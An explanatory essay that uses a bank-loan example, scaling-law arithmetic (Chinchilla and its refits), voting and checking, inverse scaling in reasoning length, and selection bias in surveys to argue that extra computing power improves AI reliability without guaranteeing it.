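# Whether computing power can guarantee reliable AI decisions

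## The claim and the terms it depends on

Many of the AI systems that banks, hospitals and public offices use to make decisions learn from data. To separate good borrowers from bad ones, for example, a program derives something that works like a rule from a large number of past cases, rather than following a rule written by a programmer. *Compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to build a system (training compute) or to produce one answer (inference compute). In some systems, this number is enormous.

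The sceptical claim is that speed and computing power do not ensure that an AI decision is true or dependable. People tend to trust AI systems without assessing them, because a machine that has gone through millions of files and answers in a second seems unlikely to be wrong. *Towards Risk‐Free Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Alzubaidi, 2023) states that abundant data, advanced algorithms and high computing power have made these systems more complex and more efficient, and treats this as a reason to assess whether they are reliable.

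The opposing view is that errors fade as compute grows. Nielsen (2025), in *AI Hallucinations on the Decline*, argued that hallucinations (plausible but false statements, or invented sources) become rarer as language models, the systems behind chatbots, get bigger. He saw this as consistent with the scaling laws that link a model's size, data and compute to its average error. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors made a broader claim in their book *Noise*, that "mechanical prediction is superior to people." An opinion column in Communications of the ACM, *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?*, quotes that line and disputes how far it applies. According to *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026), the most reliable methods also demand the most computing power. Compute does help reliability, so the claim worth examining is the narrower one that compute does not *ensure*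 it.

Later results have undercut arguments on both sides. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, predicted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025", Nieman Lab reported. In September of that year, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) said that GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less than earlier models but still did so. The sceptical column relied on ARC, a set of puzzles that people solved far better than any program when the test was released. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) has since reported a verified score of 97.5% on the first version of the test for Anthropic's model of that name. Lists of current failures go out of date, and a falling error rate does not show how low it will eventually go. It is more useful to examine how an AI decision is made and where in that process computation acts.

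### From an applicant to a decision

Suppose a woman asks a bank for a loan of €10,000. Whether she will repay depends on the *world*, including her job, her health, her brother's debts and next year's economy. The bank's *recorded data* covers little of this. It consists of a few dozen fields such as income, existing debts and missed payments.

To learn from past loans, the bank also needs to know how they turned out, so it gives each former customer a *label*, "repaid" or "defaulted". *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) points out that refused applicants never get the chance to repay, so the bank has labels only for people it chose to lend to.

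The *model* is a mathematical function that turns the fields of an application into an output, here a probability of repayment, p. Its adjustable numbers are called weights. *Training* adjusts the weights to lower the *loss*, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. One common loss for probabilities is −ln(p) when the customer repaid and −ln(1 − p) when she defaulted. A prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if she repaid and 2.30 if she defaulted, so a confident mistake adds about twenty times as much loss as an equally confident correct prediction. The training program computes the average loss over all past customers, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats.

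Compute first comes in here. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first stage of training the largest general-purpose models takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. An ordinary computer is usually enough to train a credit model.

Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. The bank feeds in the woman's application and the model returns an *output*, say 0.90. Running a trained model on a new case is called *inference*, and it is the second stage that uses compute. A credit model needs a negligible amount. Language models can use far more by producing long chains of intermediate text before they answer. Bengio and colleagues attribute much of the recent gain in capability to this technique and others that developers apply after the initial training.

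Last comes the *action*: the bank lends or refuses.

More compute in training can help the model fit the patterns in the labelled records more closely, and more compute in inference can help it extract more from a given application. Neither can supply information that the form has no field for, or the missing outcomes of people the bank turned away. A bank could also use compute to read more documents about each applicant, which might help a lot, but only with facts that somebody has already recorded.

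Training also ties the model to a particular *distribution*, which is how often different inputs and outcomes occur in a given setting. A low loss on last decade's borrowers is evidence that the model will do well on this year's applicants to the extent that the two groups share a distribution.

### What a good output is

*Accuracy* is the share of cases that a system decides correctly on a stated set of cases. The stated set matters, since a figure for salaried applicants in one city is no figure for farmers. Accuracy also leaves out what happens in the remaining cases. OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, that show how much this can hide:

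| Result on SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong answers | 26% | 75% |
| No specific answer | 52% | 1% |

The older o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than the newer model, but it almost never declined to answer and gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as a result. Anyone who acts on the answers would want the newer model for that reason.

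*Reliability* requires more than accuracy. Bengio and colleagues define it broadly, as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends. For decisions, a narrower definition is useful, in which a reliable system is consistently correct across repeated runs and changed conditions, and fails in ways people can foresee. A loan system that is right on 95% of files is still unreliable if it gives a different answer when a clerk submits the same file twice, or if it is wrong about nearly every self-employed applicant.

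*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. If the bank's model is calibrated, about nine in ten of the applicants to whom it assigns 0.90 repay. A calibrated model isn't necessarily informative. One that gave every applicant the bank's overall repayment rate would be calibrated but useless for choosing among them. According to OpenAI, being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate. In its example, a small model that can't handle Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that can handle some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. A shortage of computing power is therefore probably not the main reason a system is badly calibrated.

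The fourth property applies to systems that produce text. An output has *authenticity* when the facts it states are true and the sources it cites exist and contain what it attributes to them. In a 2024 article for United Nations University, *Never Assume That the Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Information Equals the Truth*, Tshilidzi Marwala described asking Google's Gemini about his grandmother, Tshianeo Marwala. The reply gave her name but described him, a former vice-chancellor of the University of Johannesburg known for his work on AI. Most of the details were true of him, but the answer was false. If the bank uses a language model to draft its refusal letters, a letter can contain the same kind of error.

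### A sound prediction and a bad decision

Even a well-calibrated 0.90 does not settle whether the bank should lend. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, worked through this case. Let α be the bank's profit if the customer repays, β its loss if she defaults, and γ what it would earn by putting the money elsewhere. Lending brings an expected pα − (1 − p)β and refusing brings γ, so a bank that wants the highest expected profit should lend only if

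p > (β + γ) / (α + β).

With invented figures of α = €1,000, β = €9,000 and γ = €200, the threshold is 9,200 / 10,000, or 0.92, so the woman's 0.90 falls short. Among a hundred applicants like her, "will repay" is the right prediction for ninety. Yet a bank that lends to all hundred earns €90,000 from those who repay and loses €90,000 on those who default, when it could have made €20,000 elsewhere. If the bank charges more interest, so that α is €2,000, and her chance of repaying stays the same, the threshold drops to about 0.84 and the bank should lend, even though the model and its output have not changed.

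Scantamburlo and colleagues add that a decision, unlike a prediction, has no "ground truth" to check it against. It is good or bad relative to an aim, and the applicant or a regulator may have a different aim from the bank's. *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal* (2025) shows more generally that, when each action changes the situation for the next decision, the conditions under which a predictive model leads to the best decisions differ from the usual goal of predicting accurately. A decision must also be feasible. A model that scores applicants one at a time may approve six hundred loans when the bank has money for five hundred. Learned systems can produce such infeasible decisions unless designers build in the constraints, a problem that *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026) treats as still open in high-stakes settings.

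In the loan example the bank could at least notice its losses, but in medicine the usual check can mislead. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer end-stage cancer patients. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth, and reserves the treatment for patients with slow-growing tumours because their prospects are good. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the patients it helps.

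In an invented example, 50 of 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 50 have fast-growing ones. When everyone gets the treatment, 30 of the slow group and 20 of the fast group survive six months. Under the new policy, 30 of the slow group still survive but only 10 of the fast group do, so ten more people die. The standard score for such models is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, counting ties as half. It rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the policy widens the survival gap that the model predicts, so a hospital that monitored only this score would count the policy as a success.

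Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved, for a simplified setting in which the old policy treated everyone or no one, that a model well calibrated both before and after its introduction is of no use for the decision. If the predicted frequencies held at both times, the frequencies did not change, so the new policy altered no outcomes. The hospital used the model to predict how long patients live, but it needed to know how much longer they live *with treatment*. A bigger model would only make the first prediction more precise.

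### Three meanings of "guarantee"

People who ask whether computing power guarantees good decisions may have quite different promises in mind.

The strictest guarantee is that the system makes no error on any allowed input. Engineers can sometimes prove this formally in confined settings. *Can We Trust Artificial Intelligence?*, from the Caltech Science Exchange, gives the example of a drone whose landing software provably produces a stable landing. It contrasts this with a self-driving car, which has to cope with people whose behavior is hard to predict. Loan predictions can't be guaranteed error-free. If two past applicants filled in identical forms, and one repaid while the other defaulted, a model that works from the form can't tell them apart. If it gives both the same answer, it is wrong about one of them, however much computing power the bank uses. OpenAI likewise says that some questions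 can't be answered by any system, whatever its size or its ability to search and reason. It also notes that a system can abstain on those questions and so avoid stating falsehoods. But the bank still has to decide on the loan, and the loan officer who receives the doubtful file has the same form to go by.

In this sense, the sceptical claim is true but rather trivial. One counterexample proves it, and the same counterexample shows that no other way of lending money guarantees reliable decisions either.

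A second kind of guarantee bounds the error *rate*, with a stated probability under stated assumptions. Suppose the bank uses a program to copy incomes from payslips, checks 1,000 payslips drawn at random, and finds no mistakes. If the true error rate were ε, the chance of finding none would be (1 − ε)^1000, which is below 5% once ε exceeds about 0.3%. The bank can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.3%, provided future payslips come from the same distribution. Conformal prediction also gives this kind of guarantee by attaching to each output a set of possible answers with a chosen error rate.

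The two meanings are easy to separate. The title of a 2025 talk by the mathematician Suzuki, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, rules out the first kind of guarantee but suggests the second may be possible. A sceptic about the second kind needs evidence, because extra compute may well push the error rate below whatever a given use can tolerate. But the bound on that rate assumes that future cases will resemble the sample, and extra compute cannot ensure this because it depends on the world.

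The loosest meaning is a good record so far, such as fifty thousand loans with few complaints. Such a record is evidence, and Bengio and colleagues found that AI systems had generally become more reliable since January 2025. They also found that no combination of methods yet ensures the high reliability that critical domains require, and that developers often cannot predict specific failures or show that they will not occur. Anyone who disputes a good record has to show where it no longer holds, or that it measures the wrong quantity, as the hospital's did.

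Human decisions also carry no guarantee in the first sense, and seldom one in the second. Studies cited by the Caltech Science Exchange found that doctors have diagnosed pain differently in patients of different racial and ethnic groups, and a consistent system might avoid some of that. For a bank choosing between officers and a model, the practical comparison is how often each makes errors and what kinds. Bengio and colleagues write that AI failures differ from human ones because they are novel, hard to predict and can occur on a large scale, and because users tend to trust an answer that sounds confident.

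The kind of errors a model makes can matter more than how many it makes. Suppose a bank has 10,000 applicants, 500 of them seasonal workers. Its officers get 500 cases wrong, spread across all sorts of people. The model gets only 400 wrong, but all 400 are seasonal workers it wrongly marks as bad risks. The model has the lower error rate, yet it wrongly refuses four in five seasonal workers, and they will be refused again at every other branch that uses it.

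## What more computing power improves

A bank whose model wrongly refuses hundreds of seasonal workers could buy more computing power and train a larger model, and the history of AI gives it some reason to hope this would help. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the classic argument for using more computation, Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation had beaten methods built on human expertise "by a large margin".

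The program that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Go followed a similar pattern about twenty years later, with the addition of self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat systems built on human knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning later did better still with even less built-in knowledge. Sutton's explanation is that the cost of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially, so methods that can use more computation keep improving, while building in expertise brings an early gain and then a plateau.

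Chess and Go have advantages that lending lacks, though. Their rules are fully known, a program can play itself millions of times, and every game ends in an undisputed result. A bank can't produce new borrowers by self-play. In speech recognition, Sutton attributes the gains to more computation "together with learning on huge training sets". His essay also compares methods with one another, and the best available method can still make many mistakes.

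Developments since then have mostly supported Sutton's view, as rising scores on the ARC puzzles suggest. But better data, new training methods and other changes can raise benchmark scores at the same time. To isolate the effect of compute, researchers have to train many similar models and vary only their size and the amount of data.

### The scaling law, term by term

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, did this with more than 400 language models. The smallest had 70 million weights, or parameters, and the largest over 16 billion. Each model learned to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large collection of text. Its loss was the same −ln(p) as in the loan example, where p is now the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The researchers found that a short formula described the average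 loss L:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that the researchers estimated from their results.

E is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor, one that assigned each token its true probability in each context. Even this predictor could not always predict the next token correctly, because people can continue most sentences in more than one way.

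The term A/N^α is the loss added by using a finite model. A network with N parameters can only approximate the ideal predictor, and this added loss shrinks as N grows. The term B/D^β is the loss added by finite training, since the model is trained on only a sample of text and for a limited number of steps.

Training compute depends on both the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D). Processing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Training therefore takes roughly 6ND operations in total.

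Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. They also trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives the following values for a model of that size and for one with ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data:

| Term | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens |
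|---|---|---|
| E | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| A/N^α | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| B/D^β | 0.163 | 0.086 |
| Total loss L | 1.937 | 1.814 |

The second model needs a hundred times as much compute. The part of the loss that training can reduce falls by half, from 0.247 to 0.124, while E, the part it cannot reduce, does not change. Halving the reducible part again would take roughly another hundredfold increase in compute.

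The total loss falls by only 6%, but small differences in loss can matter a great deal. Chinchilla used about the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and far less training data. By the formula, Gopher's loss would be 1.993, only 0.056 above Chinchilla's. Yet Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, an improvement of more than 7% over Gopher. The 0.123 difference in the table could therefore also correspond to a large improvement in performance.

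Performance also depends on how developers divide compute between model size and training data. Gopher and Chinchilla had the same compute budget, and Chinchilla did better because its developers used more of it for data and less for model size. According to the formula, even an infinitely large model trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.853, because the middle term would vanish but the data term would not. The 700-billion-parameter model in the table has a lower loss.

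E is the *entropy* of text, a measure of how unpredictable the next token is on average, not an error rate. The next word is nearly certain after "The capital of France is", but it could be any of hundreds after "My sister works as a". A loss of 1.69 means that the ideal predictor gives the actual next token a geometric average probability of about 18%. The two models in the table give it about 14% and 16%. None of these numbers is the share of questions a model answers correctly. An ideal predictor of text would also match what people write, including their mistakes.

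### How well anyone knows the floor

Later researchers have revised the constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 usable data points from a chart in the original paper by reading the position and colour of each dot. Their best fit puts E at 1.817, with a standard error of 0.03, and changes the other constants too. They traced the discrepancy to a fitting program that had stopped too early and to the paper's rounding of β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which was enough to distort the predictions. They also found the original confidence intervals implausibly narrow, because intervals that tight would have required about 600,000 training runs.

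With the new constants, the loss of a Chinchilla-sized model is 1.974, and the tenfold enlargement lowers it to 1.886. The reducible part falls by more than half, from 0.157 to 0.069, but it was smaller to begin with than under the original formula. That formula gave the enlarged model a loss of 1.814, just below the new fit's floor of 1.817. The new constants would therefore make that loss unreachable, although the difference is well within the standard error.

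Other estimates of the floor are higher still. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) used 217 of the smaller Chinchilla runs and got E values between about 1.89 and 1.91, depending on the fitting method. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to results on a different collection of web text, C4, and its constants imply an E of about 1.87. E depends on the text, so it should vary somewhat between collections.

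The overall pattern is more robust than the constants. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts in the original Chinchilla paper were ambiguous by up to 15.2%. They repeated the analysis with three versions of the counts and found no meaningful change in the constants or in the paper's practical advice to use about 20 tokens per parameter. When they deliberately distorted the counts by adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters for every model, the constant E ranged from 1.565 to 1.897, but most of the conclusions held under sizeable distortions.

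The uncertainty matters most in extrapolation. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for alternative curves that fit each of four published sets of training runs at least as well as the curve from the standard procedure. When they extended these curves to 300 times the largest training compute in each set, the estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 in one set and 146 in another. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that, on the original Chinchilla data, the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened between the runs used to fit it and the runs it had to predict.

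These results leave little doubt that loss falls as models and data grow, with diminishing returns. How far it can fall is much less certain. Estimates of E from the Chinchilla data run from 1.69 to about 1.91, a spread of 0.22, which is nearly as large as the whole reducible loss in the first column of the table. No theorem justifies the extrapolation either. Zhao (2026) writes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a scaling law may summarise what happens without giving a complete causal explanation. Developers can use scaling laws to plan a budget, but not to certify individual decisions such as a bank's decision on a loan.

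### The floor under a decision

Decisions also have a minimum error rate, called the *Bayes error*, which is the share of cases that the best possible rule gets wrong when it has only the recorded information.

Suppose 200 applicants have identical records and 30% of them will default. Predicting that all of them will repay gets 60 wrong, and predicting that all of them will default gets 140 wrong. Predicting default for a random 30%, to match the true frequency, gets about 84 wrong on average. So the best yes/no rule errs on 30% of this group.

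In general, let p(x) be the probability that an applicant with record x repays. The best rule predicts the more likely outcome, so it errs with probability min(p(x), 1 − p(x)). The Bayes error is the average of this probability over all applicants.

The group of 200 has a minimum average loss as well as a minimum error rate of 30%. A model reaches the minimum loss by giving each person the correct probability of repaying, 0.7, which makes the average loss −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or about 0.61. This minimum corresponds to E, which Hoffmann and colleagues describe as the Bayes risk of predicting the next token.

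More compute can bring a model's error rate closer to the Bayes error, but it can't lower the Bayes error itself. For a given population of applicants, only new information can do that. Suppose the bank starts to ask for rent records, and these split the 200 applicants into two groups of 100. In one group 5% default, and in the other 55%. The best rule now predicts "repaid" for the first group and "default" for the second, and gets 5 + 45 = 50 wrong instead of 60.

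New information doesn't always reduce the number of wrong predictions. If the rent records had split the applicants into groups with default rates of 20% and 40%, the best rule would still predict "repaid" for everyone and still get 60 wrong, although the minimum loss would fall from 0.61 to 0.59. The better probabilities could still help a bank that lends to anyone with at least a 75% chance of repaying, because it could now accept the hundred applicants in the 20% group.

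In practice, nobody can look up the Bayes error. With dozens of fields on the form, very few applicants have identical records, so the bank can't count how many of each kind default. Its model's error rate on a large enough set of new cases gives only an upper limit on the Bayes error. When the model errs on 12% of applicants, a larger one might help a great deal if the Bayes error is 4%, but nearly all the money spent on it would be wasted if the Bayes error is 11%. The bank can try a few larger models and see whether the error rate falls. If it stops falling, the models may have reached the Bayes error, or they may need more past cases to learn from.

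### What an average can hide

Scaling laws describe average loss, which can improve while some cases get much worse. Suppose a bank trains a larger model, and the average loss falls from 0.10 to 0.08 for 999 in every 1,000 applicants. The remaining applicants have just returned from twenty years abroad, and their loss rises from 2 to 6. For them, the probability the model assigns to the true outcome drops from about 14% to 0.25%, so it now assigns almost all the probability to the wrong outcome. The average loss reported for all applicants still falls by about 16%, from 0.102 to 0.086.

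These numbers are invented, and larger models often get better on unusual cases too. But the bank can't tell from the average whether the model has improved or worsened on those cases, because a thousand small improvements can outweigh one very large deterioration. Nothing in the training program discourages this.

The loss also doesn't measure harm. It depends only on the probability that the model gave to the true outcome, so a confident mistake about a €500 overdraft adds as much to the average loss as an equally confident mistake about a family's mortgage. Developers can give some mistakes more weight in training, but someone has to decide how much each kind of mistake matters.

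Rare failures are also hard to find by testing. If a model fails badly on one case in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random cases has about a 90% chance of including no such failures. A bank that used the model to process a million applications a year would have about a hundred of them. Lowering the model's average loss might reduce that number, but the bank would have to look for those cases directly to find out.

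### More compute for each answer

A model can use inference compute to reason at greater length or to answer the same question many times. Repeated answers are useful only with a way to choose among them, commonly a vote or a checker.

Suppose a model answers a yes/no question correctly 70% of the time, and eleven runs make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when at least six runs are right. The probability of this is the sum of C(11, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(11−k) for k from 6 to 11, where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k runs are right. This is about 92%. Under these assumptions, adding more runs can bring the probability as close to 100% as desired, using only more computing power.

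However, this calculation holds only if the runs' errors are independent, and eleven runs of one model share the same weights, training data and question. If all eleven are wrong on the same 30% of questions, the vote is right 70% of the time, no more often than a single run, and the bank has paid eleven times as much.

Real cases probably lie in between. Suppose every run gives the same wrong answer on 20% of questions, while on the rest each run is right 87.5% of the time and the mistakes are independent. A single run is still right 70% of the time overall. Voting across eleven runs raises this to about 80%, and voting across a thousand also gives 80%, because eleven votes already remove almost all the independent mistakes and voting can't remove the shared ones.

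Taking a majority vote across runs can reduce accuracy, because it makes the model's more common answer even more likely. On a yes/no question where each run has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of eleven independent runs is right about 25% of the time. A unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence when nobody knows how often the runs make the same errors.

Voting doesn't affect the Bayes error either. If all eleven runs correctly estimate that an applicant has a 70% chance of repaying, they will all predict "repaid", and the vote will be wrong for the three in ten such applicants who default.

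Checking each answer can work better than taking a vote, because only one attempt has to be correct. Suppose each attempt at a hard problem has a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts is correct is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%. A vote would usually miss the correct answer, particularly if most of the failed attempts gave the same wrong one. But if a program can recognise a correct answer with certainty, as software can for a formal mathematical proof, the developer gets a correct answer nearly 99.5% of the time.

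An imperfect checker limits how much extra attempts can improve reliability. Suppose the checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, and the developer uses the first answer it accepts. If about 100 of 1,000 attempts are correct, the checker accepts those and about 45 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only 69% of the time. Generating more attempts makes it more likely that the checker accepts something, but the 69% doesn't change. If the checker accepted only 1% of wrong answers, the figure would rise to 92%.

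Repeated attempts are most useful when answers can be checked easily and strictly. A loan officer has no such check on the day of the decision. The only real test of the prediction is whether the customer repays, and that may take years to find out.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

The remaining way to use inference compute is to have a model reason for longer in a single attempt. This generally helps, but in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which it hurts. They tested nine models: three from Anthropic, where several of the researchers worked (Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4), three from OpenAI (o3-mini, o4-mini and o3), and three open-weight models (Qwen3-32B, QwQ 32B and DeepSeek R1).

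The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled experiments, they told the model how much to reason by giving it a token budget or choosing one of its built-in effort levels. In the natural experiments, they gave no such instruction but collected five answers to each question, ranked them by length, and compared the accuracy of the shortest answers with that of the longest.

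In the simplest task, the prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, adds one to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with longer reasoning. DeepSeek R1 did much worse in the natural experiments, where its accuracy with five irrelevant statements fell from 70% in the shortest answers to 30% in the longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was steadier.

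When the distractors were pieces of code instead, Opus 4 fell to about 80% in the controlled experiments, R1 barely changed, and o3 improved with longer reasoning. The effect therefore depended on the model as well as the task.

The models' written reasoning suggests one cause. In some cases they considered the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant numbers, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt. To investigate this, Gema and colleagues disguised easy questions as famous puzzles. One question gave the probability that two people in a room share a birthday and then asked how many rooms there were. Opus 4 and R1 again lost accuracy as they reasoned for longer in the controlled experiments. Oddly, o3 did better when the prompt contained more distractors. The researchers attribute this to the extra material making the famous puzzle harder to recognise, so that the model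 was less likely to apply the standard solution.

In another task, closer to the decisions that banks and schools make, the models had to predict the grades of 500 students from facts about their lives, such as hours of study, hours of sleep and level of stress. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the actual grade. In the controlled experiments, when Opus 4 had no examples to learn from, thousands of extra tokens of reasoning moved its predictions away from study time and towards sleep and stress, and its errors grew. Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse with longer reasoning, while Qwen3-32B got better. Adding 8 or 16 other students, with their grades, to the prompt largely corrected the problem and made every model more accurate.

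The models also worked on 200 logic puzzles in which a set of clues determines who has which job, pet or house. In the natural experiments, Opus 4, o3 and R1 were all less accurate in their longer answers, where they tended to test one hypothesis after another and revisit deductions that were already sound. But the errors may have caused the extra length, because a model that has gone wrong early may write more as it tries to resolve the contradictions. The controlled experiments are better evidence of whether length causes errors, and their results on these puzzles were mixed. Opus 4, for example, improved at first, then got worse, then recovered.

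The counting task is more convincing, since Opus 4 lost accuracy in both kinds of experiment. But Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to expose failures, and on standard arithmetic tests the models remained highly accurate as they reasoned for longer. The experiments refute the belief that more inference compute can only help, but they don't show that longer reasoning is not worthwhile in general.

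All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since overtaken them, so the percentages are out of date. Developers may have removed the weakness from some later models, or only shifted it to other tasks. A high score on hard problems would not show that the weakness is gone, because the models that failed to count two pieces of fruit were also among the strongest of their time. Gema and colleagues recommend testing each model at a range of reasoning lengths. A bank would do this by running its own past applications through the model at low, medium and high effort, and checking whether the highest setting is also the most accurate.

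## Errors already present in the data

Training treats every label as correct, so a model lowers its loss by matching false labels too, and more computing power helps it match them more closely.

Suppose a bank moved its files to new software ten years ago, and the conversion wrongly marked one in five repaid loans from its rural branches as defaults. Among rural customers with a certain kind of record, 10% really did default. The files show those 10% plus a fifth of the remaining 90%, or 28%. The estimate that best fits the files is therefore a 28% chance of default, nearly three times the true figure. A small model that missed the pattern in the rural branches might come closer to the truth. Testing the model on more old files wouldn't expose the problem, because they contain the same false defaults, so 28% would look perfectly calibrated.

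Random mistakes do less damage. Suppose clerks had instead flipped one label in ten at random, for all customers and in both directions. A customer with a true probability p of repaying would have a recorded probability of 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p. This keeps every probability on the same side of one half and preserves their order, so a model with enough records still predicts the more likely outcome and ranks customers correctly. But its probabilities are wrong. Even someone certain to repay gets only 0.90, so a bank that lends only at 0.92 or above, as in the earlier example, would lend to nobody. The bank could correct the probabilities with simple algebra if it knew how often its clerks made mistakes, but the files don't contain that number.

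### When the recorded cases are unusual

Records can all be true and still mislead if the people in them differ from the people left out. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error this causes in an average.

In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 loan applicants, 2,000 would default if they got a loan. A bank lends to the 5,000 it considers safest, and 500 of them default. The default rate in the bank's files is 10%, although the rate for all applicants would be 20%.

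The derivation uses two numbers for each applicant. R is 1 if the files contain the person's outcome and 0 otherwise. G is 1 if the person would default and 0 otherwise. The average of R is f, the share of the population recorded, here 0.5. The default rate in the files is the average of R × G over all applicants, divided by f, which is 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.10. The error is this rate minus the true average of G, 0.2, and it rearranges to the *covariance* of R and G divided by f. The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, and it measures whether being recorded and defaulting go together. Here it is 0.05 − 0.5 × 0.2 = −0.05, so the error is −0.05 / 0.5 = −0.10.

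A covariance is a correlation, which lies between −1 and 1, multiplied by the standard deviations of the two quantities. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f leaves √((1 − f)/f), so

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

where ρ is the correlation between being recorded and the outcome, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. For the bank, ρ is −0.25, the middle factor is 1 and σ is 0.4, which again gives −0.10. The formula is pure algebra. It holds however people came to be in the data, provided that the recorded values are true.

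Meng applied it to the 2016 US presidential election. He used a large survey, the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and intending to vote for Donald Trump. If 1% of eligible voters responded and support was evenly split, such a small correlation would mean that 0.95% of Trump's supporters responded, compared with 1.05% of other eligible voters.

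With f at 0.01, the middle factor is √99, or about 9.95, and σ is 0.5. The size of the error is therefore 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of n voters has a typical error of 0.5/√n, or 2.5 points when n is 400. So about 2.3 million self-selected answers are roughly as accurate as 400 random ones. Meng warns that more data makes people more confident in wrong conclusions. An analyst who mistook these answers for a random sample, for example, would report a margin of error of about 0.06 points, a fortieth of the actual error.

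Doubling the survey might not reduce the error at all. If 1.9% of Trump's supporters and 2.1% of the others answered, his share of the answers would still be 47.5%, and only the reported margin of error would shrink. In the formula, ρ would rise enough to cancel the fall in the middle factor. Recording nearly the whole population does eventually remove the error, but recording half of it may be far too little. Meng calculated that with a correlation of 0.05, answers from 115 million Americans would be no more accurate than those from a random sample of 400.

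Random sampling works because a person's outcome doesn't affect whether they are sampled. In a population of N people, ρ is then typically about 1/√N, which for American voters is under 0.0001. Without random sampling, nobody can work out ρ from the data alone, because the data don't include the people who were left out. Meng could estimate it only because the election showed the true result.

His formula concerns averages over a population, and he left individual predictions to a later paper. But a model's estimate for one applicant is close to an average over past customers with similar records, so similar reasoning applies within each group of similar applicants. Loan officers may rely partly on things the form leaves out, such as how well an applicant explains a gap in employment. If so, the people they accept may be safer than the people they refuse with identical forms, and a model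 that learns only from those accepted will be too optimistic about that whole group. Adding another million loans approved by the same officers would not correct this.

### The vaccine surveys of 2021

Surveys of Covid vaccination gave statisticians a rare chance to measure such errors, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was also counting the doses. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three online surveys with the CDC's count of adults who had received a first dose:

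| Survey | Usual number of responses | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey came closest to the CDC figure. Its 95% confidence intervals, the ranges that should contain the true value 95% of the time, included that figure in 10 of 11 waves. Delphi-Facebook's intervals were so narrow that they had almost no chance of including it. By Meng's formula, its quarter of a million weekly responses in April gave researchers less information about the vaccination rate than a random sample of ten people would have.

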